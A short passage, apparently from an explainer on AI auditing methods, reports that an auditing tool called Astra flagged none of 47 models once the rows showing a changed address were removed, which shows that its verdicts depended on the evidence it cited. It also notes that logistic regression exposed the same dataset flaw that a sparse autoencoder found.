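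Explanations need their own tests, though. When the study removed the rows that showed the changed address, Astra flagged none of the 47 models. When it removed the same number of other rows, Astra flagged 41. The verdicts therefore depended on the evidence Astra cited. Explanations also need their own baselines. For example, logistic regression exposed the same flaw in a dataset as a sparse autoencoder did.
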